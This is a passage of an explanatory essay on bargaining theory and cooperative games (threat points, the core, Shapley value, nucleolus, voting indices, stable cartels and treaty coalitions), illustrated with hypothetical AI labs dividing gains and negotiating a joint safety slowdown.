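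Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, give a formula for this in games with side payments. The stronger party gets half of the largest total the two can earn together, plus half of the advantage it can secure in the contest of threats, and the weaker party gets the rest. In the example, the shares are 5 + 1 = 6 and 5 − 1 = 4. Kalai and Kalai also note that several rival theories of threats, built on different bargaining rules, lead to the same division when utility is transferable. They offer the formula mainly as a guide for an arbitrator and don't argue that it describes how bargainers behave.

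*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) shows that using Nash's threat point sometimes leaves a party worse off than in an equilibrium the parties could have reached without a bargain. Suppose that without a deal the first party would earn nothing and the second would earn 4, while a deal would give them a total of 10 to divide. If the first party can commit to an action that would leave the payoffs at (−1, −6) should they fail to agree, the second party gets (10 − 6 + 1)/2 = 2.5 from the bargain, less than the 4 it would have earned if nobody had proposed a deal. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions*, a post by an AI alignment researcher, explores rules that give threats less weight.

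### Why a costly threat may not be believed

Nash's result depends on each party being able to bind itself in advance to carry out its threat. Without that commitment, the threat of a price war is hard to believe. Once the talks fail, the first party can start the war and lose 1, or do nothing and lose nothing. A second party that understands this will ignore the threat, and the division goes back to 5 and 5. Rubinstein's model excludes such threats for this reason.

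The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that real negotiators can often make such commitments, but he also studied how they try. The Nobel Prize's 2005 background paper on his work describes how a party can win concessions by making its own options worse. A general who burns the bridges behind his troops can't retreat, and the enemy knows it. A firm's owners can send a manager who has no authority to concede. An AI agent with fixed instructions might serve the same purpose if the other side can see the instructions and believes that nobody will change them during the talks.

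Threats are also easier to believe between parties that deal with each other repeatedly. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, extend Nash's analysis and find that enforcing threats is a much smaller problem in repeated games with contracts. A party that might not start a price war over one deal might well start one to protect its terms in the next ten. The large AI labs expect to negotiate again over standards, testing and regulation, so their threats should be taken more seriously than the one-off example suggests.

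### What lab A gains from a better fallback

The three hypothetical labs earn $6 billion, $3 billion and $1 billion a year alone, and $17 billion together. Most of what a lab earns alone is a disagreement payoff, because it keeps selling its own products during the talks. An offer to merge with a cloud company would be an outside option.

If the labs divide their surplus of 7 equally, each gets 2.33 on top of what it earns alone, so A gets 8.33. If what A earns alone rises from 6 to 8 while the three labs together are still worth 17, the surplus falls to 5 and each lab's share of it to 1.67. A then gets 9.67, which is 1.33 more than before, and B and C each get 0.67 less.

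This calculation omits the possibility that two labs leave together. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) extends Nash's axioms to groups that can walk away. Its solution still subtracts each individual's disagreement payoff before maximising the product of gains, but a group's option only sets a minimum for its members' combined payoff. Labs A and B can earn 14 as a pair. Before A's improvement, an equal division of the surplus would give them 13.67 in total, so they would object. Afterwards it would give them 14.33, and their joint option would no longer matter.

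### Spending the surplus before the talks begin

A better fallback raises A's share by 1.33, so A should be willing to spend up to 1.33 to get it. The same is true of B and C. Suppose each lab can raise its stand-alone payoff by 2 at a cost of 1. Each will do so whatever the others do, because its share rises by 1.33. But once all three have paid, they receive the same 8.33, 5.33 and 3.33 as before, less 1 each. Together they have spent 3 of their surplus of 7.

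*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models this problem as a dispute over land. Each of two parties divides its labour between making guns and producing goods. More guns improve its chance of winning a fight but leave less output to share. After arming, the parties avoid the fight and divide the land by a rule they both knew from the start. Guns can also stand for less violent costs, such as legal fees before a settlement.

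How much the parties arm depends on the bargaining rule. The equal-gains rule, which equalises gains over the disagreement point, rewards arming directly, because an armed party gets the whole benefit of its stronger claim while both parties bear the loss of output. The equal-sacrifice rule, which makes each party give up the same amount from its best possible payoff, is less sensitive to threats. When the parties are alike, both do better under equal sacrifice than under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, and better under Kalai-Smorodinsky than under equal gains. When they are very different or the land matters little, no rule is best for both. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* adds that Nash bargaining always leads to some arming, while other rules can lead to none if the gains from trade are large.

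Changing the bargaining rule would help labs less if they could settle in cash. The rules give different results in the land model because extra land is worth less to a party that already has plenty. When one party gains exactly what the other gives up, equal sacrifice divides the surplus equally, just as the other rules do, and all of them reward a better disagreement payoff by the same amount. Labs that settle in cash would need another way to remove the incentive to improve that payoff, such as basing shares on what each lab earned before anyone proposed talks.

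### When faster AI development is spending of this kind

A stronger model usually raises what a lab can earn alone, so developing one before talks improves the lab's terms. Whether this wastes resources depends on how much the model adds to the joint total. If A's new model would earn 2 billion a year with or without a deal, both A's stand-alone payoff and the joint total rise by 2 billion, the latter from 17 to 19 billion. A then gets 10.33 billion and B and C lose nothing, so A has made an ordinary investment and captured its full return. But the result is different if the labs are negotiating a pacing agreement, which would deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. If that agreement would keep the new model off the market, the total stays at 17 billion and A has paid only for a larger share of it.

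An agreement that limits each lab to the capabilities it has on the day of signing creates a similar incentive, since every lab would want to be further ahead by then. Talks about a slowdown could therefore speed up development for a while. This would be hard to prove, because labs' customers and investors want faster progress anyway. Setting the limits by an earlier date would weaken the incentive, although the labs that had advanced most since that date would resist it.

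Bargaining can also discourage useful spending when the other side gets the benefit. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as buyers and sellers. A seller could spend $8,000 to adapt a product, which raised its value to one particular buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The buyer then named a price. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Once the seller has spent the money, it will accept almost any price.

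The agents, which were told to maximise profit, behaved as the theory predicts. No seller invested in adapting the product in any of the 288 games without a contract, whereas 41.5% of human pairs had invested in an earlier experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz. In a separate test, AI buyers offered at most $1,000 for a product that the seller had already adapted. Every seller adapted the product when the buyer held an option to buy at $15,000 and could not renegotiate, but none did when the buyer could let the option lapse and make its own offer. The renegotiable contract had raised investment among people to 67.2%. Removing the instruction to maximise profit made no difference in the three set-ups where Yao and colleagues tried it.

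These were one-off games with the payoffs stated in full, so agents might behave differently in a long relationship. But the results suggest that AI agents can work out how later bargaining will affect an investment made now. A lab faces the same problem if it pays for safety tools that only its partners can use. Before building them, it should agree with its partners on who pays, on terms they can't reopen.

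### When no agreement is bad for everyone

A fallback can also be a disaster that all parties share. If they would lose equally, the threat of disaster makes an agreement more valuable without giving either side better terms. Suppose two labs would gain 10 in total from an agreement, and each expects to lose 5 without one because they would race and neglect safety. The surplus is 20, compared with 10 if each lab's fallback were zero, but each lab still gets 5 from the agreement.

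If one lab expects to lose 2 from a failure to agree and the other expects to lose 8, the same formula gives the first lab 8 and the second 2. The lab that expects the larger loss gets less, even if its estimate is more accurate. Each lab therefore has a reason to understate the loss it expects, though a rival that can't verify the claim may ignore it.

Racing can still improve a lab's terms even when it makes the fallback worse for both labs. Suppose both fallbacks are zero and A speeds up its work. This adds 2 to A's payoff without a deal, but the extra danger subtracts 3 from each lab's payoff. The disagreement point becomes (−1, −3), and A's share of the 10 rises from 5 to 6. A doesn't need to convince anyone that it will carry out a threat, because it has already done the work. If the talks then fail, both labs are worse off than if A had waited.

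## Dividing a gain among three or more parties

A deal between two parties only has to give each of them more than it would have alone. With three parties, any two can also leave and make their own deal. If the three hypothetical labs split their surplus equally, A gets $8.33 billion a year, B gets $5.33 billion and C gets $3.33 billion. But A and B could earn $14 billion as a pair, so they could drop C, take $8.5 billion and $5.5 billion, and both be better off.

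### The core

The core is the set of divisions under which no group could do better by leaving to act alone. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, describes it as the outcomes that no coalition can block. A coalition blocks a division if it could use its own worth to give every one of its members more. When utility is transferable, a division of *v(N)*, the worth of the grand coalition, is in the core if

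*x(S) ≥ v(S)* for every coalition *S*, where *x(S)* is the total that the members of *S* receive.

A and B must get at least 14 of the 17 that all three labs earn together, so C can get at most 3. A and C must get at least 10, so B can get at most 7. B and C must get at least 6, so A can get at most 11. Each of these limits equals the amount the lab adds to what the other two earn together. Each lab must also get at least what it earns alone, which is 6 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C.

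The limits on B and C protect A better than its own fallback does. B and C can take at most 10 between them, so A always gets at least 7, although it earns only 6 alone. The core is therefore a four-sided region with corners at (11, 3, 3), (11, 5, 1), (9, 7, 1) and (7, 7, 3). It excludes the equal split of the surplus, but the labs still have up to $4 billion a year of A's income to argue about. (All of this assumes that a pair's earnings don't depend on what the third lab does after they leave.)

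### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that selects a single division, the Shapley value, which gives each party the average value it adds over all orders of joining. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes this as a player's expected marginal worth "to a coalition formed at random". Suppose the labs join one at a time and each receives what it adds. If they join in the order A, B, C, then A gets 6, B raises the total to 14 and gets 8, and C gets the last 3.

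| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 9 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

Real labs don't join in random order. The main argument for the average is that it is the only rule that meets four axioms, which Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, lists by name:

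1. Efficiency: the payoffs add up to the worth of the grand coalition.
2. Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same payoff.
3. Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
4. Additivity: if the same players face two games at once, each gets the sum of what it would get in the two games separately.

Shapley's original list, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, has only three axioms because its version of efficiency also covers null players.

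Additivity lets us break the labs' game into pieces, divide each one separately, and add up the shares. A, B and C start with 6, 3 and 1. Pairing up adds 5 for A and B, 3 for A and C, and 2 for B and C. These amounts add up to 20, but the three labs together earn only 17, so the last piece is a loss of 3 shared by all three, perhaps because some of the savings overlap. The labs that share a piece are interchangeable within it, so by symmetry and efficiency they split it equally, and by the null-player axiom any other lab gets none of it. A therefore gets 6 + 2.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 9. The same method gives B 5.5 and C 2.5.

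Additivity is also the easiest axiom to question, because it makes a lab's share of this deal depend on a principle about other games that nobody is playing. Neyman's paper partly answers this objection. It shows that the axioms determine a game's value even if we apply them only to games built by adding and subtracting that game's subgames, which are the smaller games that its coalitions could play among themselves.

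The labs' Shapley value is in the core, since A and B get 14.5 together and could earn only 14 by leaving. Shapley proved in 1965 that the value is always in the core of a convex game, where a player never adds less to a coalition after others have joined it. In such a game, the value is the centre of gravity of the core's corners. The labs' game isn't quite convex, because B adds 8 to A but only 7 to A and C together.

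In other games, the Shapley value can fall outside the core, so a division that rewards contributions in a reasonable way can break up an alliance that other terms would have held together. Suppose A and C find a way to raise their joint worth from 10 to 13. Averaging over the six orders now gives A 9.5, B 4.5 and C 3. A and C receive 12.5 in total but could get 13 by themselves, so they would do better without B. Other divisions, such as (10.5, 3.75, 2.75), would keep everyone in. The Shapley value still gives B credit for the 8 it would add to A alone, even though A can now get most of that gain from C.

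### The nucleolus

David Schmeidler's nucleolus, published in 1969, is designed to limit any group's incentive to leave. A group's complaint is its worth minus what its members would receive under a proposed division. If the complaint is positive, the group could do better by leaving. The nucleolus makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on.

In the original example, C could earn 1 alone, and A and B could earn 14 together. If C gets 2, A and B get 15, so C and the pair are each 1 better off than if they had left. Paying C any other amount would reduce one of those margins. A and C could earn 10 by leaving, and B and C could earn 6. If A and B divide their 15 so that A gets 9.5 and B gets 5.5, both of these pairs are 1.5 better off by staying, and moving money between A and B would reduce one pair's margin. The nucleolus is therefore (9.5, 5.5, 2).

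The nucleolus gives A 0.5 more and C 0.5 less than the Shapley value does, which doubles the amount by which A and B are better off staying than leaving together. *The nucleolus of large majority games* notes that the nucleolus, unlike the Shapley value, always lies in the core when the core is non-empty. For instance, if A and C are worth 13 together, the nucleolus gives A 10.67, B 3.67 and C 2.67, and every pair gets 0.33 more than it would by leaving.

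Labs that worry mainly about defections should like this rule. C might not, because its share falls to give A and B a larger margin than they need. The rule also treats a complaint of 1 as equally serious whether one lab has it or two labs share it, which isn't obviously right.

### When every division has a group that would leave

Suppose that B and C improve their partnership too. A and B are worth 14 together, A and C are worth 13, and B and C are now worth 11. All three together are still worth 17, so no split into smaller groups would earn more in total. But the core is empty, because 17 is too little to give every pair at least what it could earn on its own. The three pairs' values add up to 38, which counts each lab's share twice, so the labs would need 19.

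If the labs start from an equal split of the surplus, the counter-offers could go like this:

| Proposal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three split the surplus equally | 8.33 | 5.33 | 3.33 |
| B and C leave together | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| A offers B a better deal | 7.5 | 6.5 | 1 |
| C offers A a better deal | 8.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B offers C a better deal | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Both members of each new pair get more than they did under the previous proposal. The last proposal repeats the one B and C made when they first left, so the cycle can start again. Every division of the 17 leaves at least one pair with less than it could earn by leaving, so starting from a fairer division wouldn't help. The nucleolus, (7.33, 5.33, 4.33), gives every pair 1.33 less than it could earn by leaving.

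Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Shapley in 1967 published the general condition for a non-empty core. The chapter *Cooperative Games* explains it in terms of players who each divide one unit of time among their coalitions. Each coalition earns a share of its worth proportional to the time its members give it. The core is non-empty if and only if no such division of time earns more in total than the grand coalition earns working full time.

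If each lab spends half its time with each partner, the pairs earn a total of half of 38, or 19. That is more than the 17 all three labs can earn together, so the core is empty. In the original example, where the pairs are worth 14, 10 and 6, they earn only 15 on the same timetable. This is the only timetable to check in a superadditive game with three players, but larger groups have many more.

The labs might escape an empty core by negotiating about more than one thing. Abe and Nakada (2021), in *Core Stability of the Shapley Value for Cooperative Games*, show that the games with a non-empty core form a cone, so adding two of them gives another. A game with an empty core can also gain a non-empty one when the players combine it with a game that has more than enough to satisfy every group. If the labs faced both the original game and the one with pairs worth 14, 13 and 11, they would have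 a total of 34 to divide, which is exactly enough to satisfy every pair if they divide it as (17, 11, 6). This only works if a pair that leaves one deal must also leave the other.

### How long the cycle can last

The labs can still reach an agreement when the core is empty. If contracts are binding, the cycle ends when two labs sign one, and the outcome may depend on who was quickest. The labs may also look further ahead than the next offer. Ray and Vohra describe such cycles as a common problem in cooperative game theory and survey models in which players foresee how others will respond. B might accept 5.33 from a three-way agreement if it expects that leaving for 6 would end with A and C forming a pair and B back at 3.

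Shinoda and Funaki tested how much the core matters when people can bargain freely. The students in their experiment played five games with an empty core and five with a non-empty one. The grand coalition formed in 82 of 600 rounds when the core was empty and in 285 of 600 when it wasn't. Shinoda and Funaki conclude that a non-empty core strongly encourages everyone to join.

The comparison probably overstates the effect, because in four of the five empty-core games players A and B could earn as much as all three together, so they had nothing to gain by including C. The two games closest to the line between an empty and a nonempty core are a better test. In one, satisfying every pair would have taken 130 when only 120 was available, and the grand coalition formed in 26 of 120 rounds. In the other, exactly one division was in the core, and the grand coalition formed in 31 of 120 rounds, but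 only one of those 31 groups chose the core division. In the game with the largest core, the grand coalition formed in 109 of 120 rounds and every agreement was in the core. The size of the core seems to matter more than whether it exists, which makes sense when people have five minutes to find a division in it.

The grand coalition was also more likely when the students could chat, and more likely still when the same three also stayed together for all ten rounds. Some groups used the chat to plan for later rounds. Ali and Liu (2026), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, model such relationships, in which promises and punishments in later dealings deter a group from leaving now. Labs that expect to keep dealing with each other may therefore keep a coalition together on terms that would fail in a single negotiation.

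### Voting power

Labs may have to divide votes as well as money. Suppose a joint safety body gives A and B 49 votes each and C 2, and needs 51 to adopt a standard. No lab can adopt a standard alone, but any two can do it together, so all three have equal power even though C has far fewer votes.

Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik turned this reasoning into a measure of voting power in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). The voters declare their support one at a time, and the one who turns a losing group into a winning one is pivotal. According to the textbook chapter *The Shapley–Shubik Model*, a voter's power is proportional to the number of orders in which that voter is pivotal. With votes of 49, 49 and 2, the second lab to declare is always pivotal. Each lab comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a third of the power.

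If one vote moves from C to A, the votes become 50, 49 and 1, and B and C can no longer pass anything without A. A is now pivotal in four of the six orders, so its power rises from one-third to two-thirds. B and C have one-sixth each, even though B has 49 times as many votes as C.

The Banzhaf index instead counts the winning groups that would lose if a particular member left. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* describes the two indices as comparable but not equivalent. With votes of 50, 49 and 1, the Banzhaf index gives A 60% of the power and the others 20% each.

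The core gives a more extreme answer. If the winners have a prize to divide, the core is empty with votes of 49, 49 and 2, because any two labs can outvote the third and take its share. With 50, 49 and 1, the only division in the core gives everything to A, because A and C can outvote B and split anything B receives, and A and B can do the same to C.

All these calculations leave out what the labs want. If A and B nearly always agree about safety standards, C's two votes will rarely decide anything. A power index is therefore more useful for designing a voting rule than for predicting a particular vote.

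### Nash bargaining when groups can leave

The equal split of the surplus, (8.33, 5.33, 3.33), is the Nash solution for three labs that can leave only one at a time. The simplest version of Vohra and Ray's extension takes the pairs' worths as fixed and maximises the product of the labs' gains,

*(x_A − 6)(x_B − 3)(x_C − 1)*,

over the divisions in the core. A and B must receive at least 14, which reduces C's share from 3.33 to 3. A and B then divide their joint gain of 5 equally, so the solution is (8.5, 5.5, 3).

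A new condition, the expansion axiom, keeps Vohra and Ray from also subtracting the pairs' worths. It applies to any two divisions that no group would block, when the rule selects one of them. There must be some way to scale up the payoffs in both divisions, while the groups' options stay the same, so that the rule still selects the scaled-up version of that division. Repeating this step makes the groups' options negligible compared with the payoffs, so the choice between the two divisions must be one the parties could have made if groups had no options at all.

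Vohra and Ray consider the axiom natural and weak. It rules out a pair's option improving its members' terms when they have no reason to use it, so anyone who thinks the option should still improve those terms has to reject the axiom.

They also develop a stricter version in which a group that threatens to leave can't freely choose how it would divide its gain. If A and B left, they would have to bargain with each other by the same rule, which would give them 8.5 and 5.5. The threat is credible only if both would gain by leaving, so an agreement among all three is safe if it gives A at least 8.5 or B at least 5.5. The solution is either (8.5, 5.25, 3.25) or (8.25, 5.5, 3.25), and the theory doesn't determine which. C gets more than the core allows because satisfying either A or B is enough to stop both from leaving.

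In this version the parties can still agree when the core is empty. Vohra and Ray prove that when utility is transferable and the parties' relative bargaining strengths are the same in every group, the grand coalition can hold together as long as no two separate groups would together earn more than it does. With pairs worth 14, 13 and 11, the solution is (8.5, 4, 4.5) or (7, 5.5, 4.5). The cycle of counter-offers stops because the rule would give B only 5.5 if A and B left together, so A can't win B back from C by offering 6.5.

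This depends on the members of a pair being unable to agree on some other split before they leave, but the students in Shinoda and Funaki's experiment often competed for partners by offering other splits. Players earned nothing alone, so the rule would have had every pair divide its money equally. But in 242 of the 265 deals between A and C, A got more than half of what A and B could have earned together, even though A and C always had less to divide than A and B would have had. C was outbidding B for A's agreement. Two labs that can sign a contract with each other before they abandon the wider talks could also agree on an unequal split, so the core is probably the safer test for them.

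### What counts as a fallback

The rules disagree mainly about how much weight to give to options that nobody is about to use.

| Rule | A | B | C | Treatment of what pairs could earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of the surplus | 8.33 | 5.33 | 3.33 | Ignored |
| Nash bargaining with credible group threats | 8.5 or 8.25 | 5.25 or 5.5 | 3.25 | A limit, if the pair would divide its money by the same rule |
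| Nash bargaining within the core | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3 | A minimum for the pair's total |
| Shapley value | 9 | 5.5 | 2.5 | Averaged into every lab's share |
| Nucleolus | 9.5 | 5.5 | 2 | A minimum to exceed by as wide a margin as possible |

Suppose B and C discover that their systems are incompatible, so they would earn only 4 together, the same as they earn separately. Both versions of Nash bargaining still give the same answers because B and C weren't going to leave as a pair anyway, just as an outside option too low to use doesn't affect a two-party deal. But the Shapley value changes to (9.67, 5.17, 2.17) because B and C now each add less by joining the other. The nucleolus changes to (10, 5, 2) because the pair's option is now too weak to limit what A can take from B.

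B and C should want a rule that counts what they could earn together, but people in their position may overlook this option because they are competing to partner with A. In 145 of Shinoda and Funaki's rounds, C accepted less from A than half of what B and C could have earned together, and B got nothing. Both would have earned more by working together and splitting the gain equally.

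## Coalitions whose effects reach outsiders

The earlier examples gave each coalition a fixed worth, *v(S)*, whatever the other labs did. That assumption doesn't fit rival labs, which react to one another and may share a danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, models two AI firms that would both lose all their future profits in a single disaster, so each firm's worth depends partly on what the other does. Economists call a coalition's effect on outsiders an externality.

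### The partition function

A partition divides all the players into separate coalitions, some of which may have only one member. Thrall and Lucas (1963), in *N-person games in partition function form*, replaced *v(S)* with a partition function, which gives a coalition a separate worth for each way the other players might group themselves.

Suppose three identical firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Each firm or cartel chooses the output that maximises its profit, given what the others produce.

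| Grouping | Profits |
|---|---|
| A, B and C separate | 9 each |
| A and B together, C alone | 16 for the pair, 16 for C |
| A, B and C together | 36 |

C alone is worth 9 in the first row and 16 in the second. When A and B form a cartel, they cut their joint output from 6 to 4 to raise the price, and C responds by raising its output from 3 to 4. The cartel earns 16, less than the combined 18 that A and B earned separately, so superadditivity fails. In *A New Class of Welfare Maximizing Stable Sharing Rules*, Eyckmans, Finus and Mallozzi (2012) point out that a common argument for superadditivity, that merged players can always go on acting as they did before, does not guarantee it when outsiders change their behaviour in response.

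If all three firms share 36 equally, each gets 12. C could earn 16 by leaving if A and B stayed together. But A and B would then earn 8 each, and could earn 9 each by splitting up, which would also leave C with 9. The full cartel may therefore survive if C anticipates that split.

Externalities also strengthen Ray's argument that free bargaining can leave a joint gain unused. Ray and Vohra note that this can't happen between two fully informed parties who can sign binding contracts, but it can with more parties if agreements are permanent. Letting the parties renegotiate can solve the problem when there are no externalities, but not always when there are.

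### Helping and hurting outsiders

Eyckmans and colleagues call an externality positive if outsiders gain, or at least don't lose, whenever another player joins the coalition. Cartels that raise prices and agreements to provide a public good, such as cleaner air, have this effect. Joint restraint by AI labs would be similar, since it would lower a risk that outsiders also face and might send them some customers. The externality is negative if outsiders lose, as when firms pool their research and keep the results to themselves. AI labs would also create a negative externality if they pooled data or computing power against a rival.

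How much an outsider can demand for joining a coalition depends on whether the coalition helps or hurts it. Suppose lab A negotiates with B and C, who will stay together and earn $6 billion if the talks fail. All three labs would earn $17 billion together, and the two sides split the surplus from a deal equally. If A would earn $6 billion alone, it gets $8.5 billion from the deal. If B and C have pooled their data and taken some of A's customers, so that A would earn only $4 billion alone, it gets $7.5 billion. If B and C have instead held back, so that A would earn $9 billion alone, it gets $10 billion, which means that a coalition that holds back must pay more to recruit the remaining labs.

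### Stable cartels

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, asked how large a cartel can grow before its members would rather be outside it. In their model, *k* identical firms form a cartel and set the price, and the other firms sell as much as they like at that price. Outsiders always earn more than members, because members have to limit their output to keep the price up. The economist George Stigler had observed in 1950 that a firm promoting a merger gets plenty of encouragement from the others but little participation.

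A cartel is internally stable if no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining:

*in(k) ≥ out(k − 1)* and *out(k) ≥ in(k + 1)*,

where *in(k)* and *out(k)* are the profits of a member and an outsider when the cartel has *k* members.

A firm that leaves the cartel earns less than outsiders do now, because its departure lowers the price. In one example from d'Aspremont and colleagues, the only stable cartel has three members whenever the industry has four or more firms. With five firms, and profits scaled so that each would earn 125 without a cartel, a member earns 137 and an outsider earns 151. A member that left would earn 136, and an outsider that joined would earn 149, so no firm gains by switching.

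Their model always has a stable cartel if the number of firms is finite. You can find one by starting with a cartel of one firm and adding firms for as long as the next one gains by joining. At that point no outsider wants to join. No member wants to leave either, since the last firm to join gained by doing so and all the firms are alike. But this kind of stability only rules out moves by one firm at a time. If groups can move together, there may be no stable arrangement, as in a three-agent example from *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (2025).

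### Five labs and a joint slowdown

Environmental treaties have the same problem as cartels, and no outside authority can force a country to stay in a treaty. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore looked for treaties that countries would keep out of self-interest. AI labs that agree to slow down without government enforcement are in a similar position.

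Suppose there are five identical labs. A lab that restrains itself gives up 2.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to every lab, including itself. A lab that does this alone has a net loss of 1.5, so none does, but if all five do it, each has a net gain of 2.5.

A coalition does whatever is best for its members in total. Two members don't restrain themselves because together they would get back only 2 for every 2.5 they gave up, but three members do because they get back 3 for the same 2.5.

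| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves would get | An outsider that joins would get | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 5 | 2.5 | – | 4 | – | 12.5 |

The coalition of three is stable. If a member left, the other two would stop restraining themselves, and it would get 0 instead of 0.5. An outsider would give up 3 to get 1.5 by joining. Coalitions of four and five fail because a member gains 1.5 by leaving. (A coalition of one also passes both tests, because a second member would change nothing, so the labs might never get started.)

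Each outsider gets six times as much as a member, so every lab would prefer that three others hold back. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns of this kind of free-riding on other developers' investments in safety.

The small number of frontier labs is an advantage for cooperation. If there were 50 labs with the same costs and benefits, the stable coalition would still have three members, but it would secure only 6% of the gain from full cooperation, compared with 60% when there are five labs. Barrett likewise concluded that treaties can do little to improve on the uncooperative outcome when many countries share a resource.

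Making restraint more valuable can reduce the number of labs that practise it. If each lab's restraint gave every lab a benefit of 2 instead of 1, two members would be enough to make restraint worthwhile, and the stable coalition would shrink from three labs to two.

*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews three decades of this research and adds a new model. In the standard models it describes, usually only two or three countries join a treaty. Yet nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, so the standard models must omit something.

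### What a departing lab expects

A lab that leaves the coalition of five gets 4 only if the other four keep restraining themselves. If it expected them all to stop, it would stay, since it would get 2.5 by staying and 0 by leaving. In the 1990s, Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens used this assumption to support a climate agreement among all countries. If the remaining members would instead continue no matter who left, even a member of the coalition of three would leave, since it would get 2 instead of 0.5. Grabisch and colleagues conclude that some theories predict small treaties and others full membership because they make different assumptions about what happens after a member leaves.

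In the five-lab case, a lab that leaves can reasonably expect the others to carry on, because the remaining four get 1.5 each by continuing and nothing by stopping. Their threat to stop is therefore hard to believe, like a threat to start a costly price war, unless they expect to face the same problem again and want to deter the next departure.

A farsighted lab would also consider who might leave after it. Grabisch and colleagues credit Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis with introducing this idea to treaty models in 2006. If one of the five labs leaves, a second will follow, and the other three will stay. The first lab to leave then gets 3, which is still more than the 2.5 it gets from full cooperation, so foresight doesn't stop it from leaving. With six labs, full cooperation gives each lab 3.5, while a lab that left would again get 3, so farsighted labs all stay.

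### Minimum-participation clauses and the cost of leaving

The labs could write the threat into the agreement with a minimum-participation clause, under which the agreement takes effect only if a certain number of parties join. If the minimum is five, a lab that refuses gets 0 instead of 4, so all five sign. If the minimum is four, four labs sign and the fifth stays out and gets 4. Labs that didn't know which of them would be left out should prefer a minimum of five, because it gives them 2.5 each instead of an average of 2.

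If one lab still refuses, the other four could sign a new agreement with a minimum of four and get 1.5 each, which is better than nothing. A lab that expects this will refuse, so the clause works only if the labs can commit to not replacing it. Requiring every signature also gives each lab a veto, which it could use to demand better terms.

Weaker cooperation sometimes has the same effect as a clause. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021) show in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* that a coalition can be large, and can grow over time, when its members cooperate only partially. Suppose each of the five labs weighs every other member's benefit at 40% of its own. A member of the full coalition then values its restraint at 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6, just above the 2.5 it gives up. With four members the value is only 2.2, so if one lab left, the rest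 would stop restraining themselves, which gives all five a reason to stay.

Another approach is to penalize leaving, for example through damage to a lab's reputation. A penalty above 1.5 would keep all five labs in the full coalition, but it wouldn't lead an outsider to join a coalition of three.

Grabisch and colleagues' model has a similar limitation. Countries join or leave one at a time, and the more a country gains from a move, the more likely it is to move next. In their example, three countries suffer from pollution and a fourth doesn't. If leaving costs nothing, the process always ends with two of the three affected countries in an agreement. An agreement among all four is stable if leaving costs at least 1.424, which is what the fourth country would gain by leaving it.

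They present this as a way to escape the small-coalition result, but by their own probabilities the process reaches full membership only 19% of the time and still ends with a pair the other 81%. It reaches full membership only when the unaffected country starts the coalition, and that country has a reason to start only because the model sets everyone's payoff at zero until somebody does. Deterring members from leaving seems better at preserving a large coalition than at creating one, and it may not always preserve one, since Canada left the Kyoto Protocol and the United States left the Paris Agreement.

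### When members differ

Differences among members don't reliably make a coalition more effective. Grabisch and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Pavlova and de Zeeuw that large stable coalitions are possible when countries differ, but only if the coalitions include countries that benefit greatly from emitting and suffer little from pollution. These countries contribute little, so membership rises much more than emissions fall.

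In the five-lab example, suppose one lab is more worried about the shared danger and gains 3 from each lab's restraint, while the others still gain 1. It will now restrain itself even alone, since 3 is more than 2.5. If it joins a coalition, the other members all leave, knowing that it will keep restraining itself. Only one lab then holds back, compared with three when all the labs were alike.

The worried lab does better by holding back outside the coalition. Three of the other labs can then form their own coalition and get 1.5 each, which brings the number of labs holding back to four. If one of the three left, the other two would stop holding back, and the lab that left would get only the 1 that the worried lab provides. The worried lab could also offer other labs something in return for joining, if it has something to give.

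### Sharing data with a rival

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, model a coalition that can hurt outsiders. Firms use their data to train machine-learning models, which lower the cost of making each unit of their product:

*cost = a + b/n^β*,

where *n* is the amount of data, *a* is the cost with a perfect model, *b* is the most that machine learning could save, and *β* is lower for harder learning tasks.

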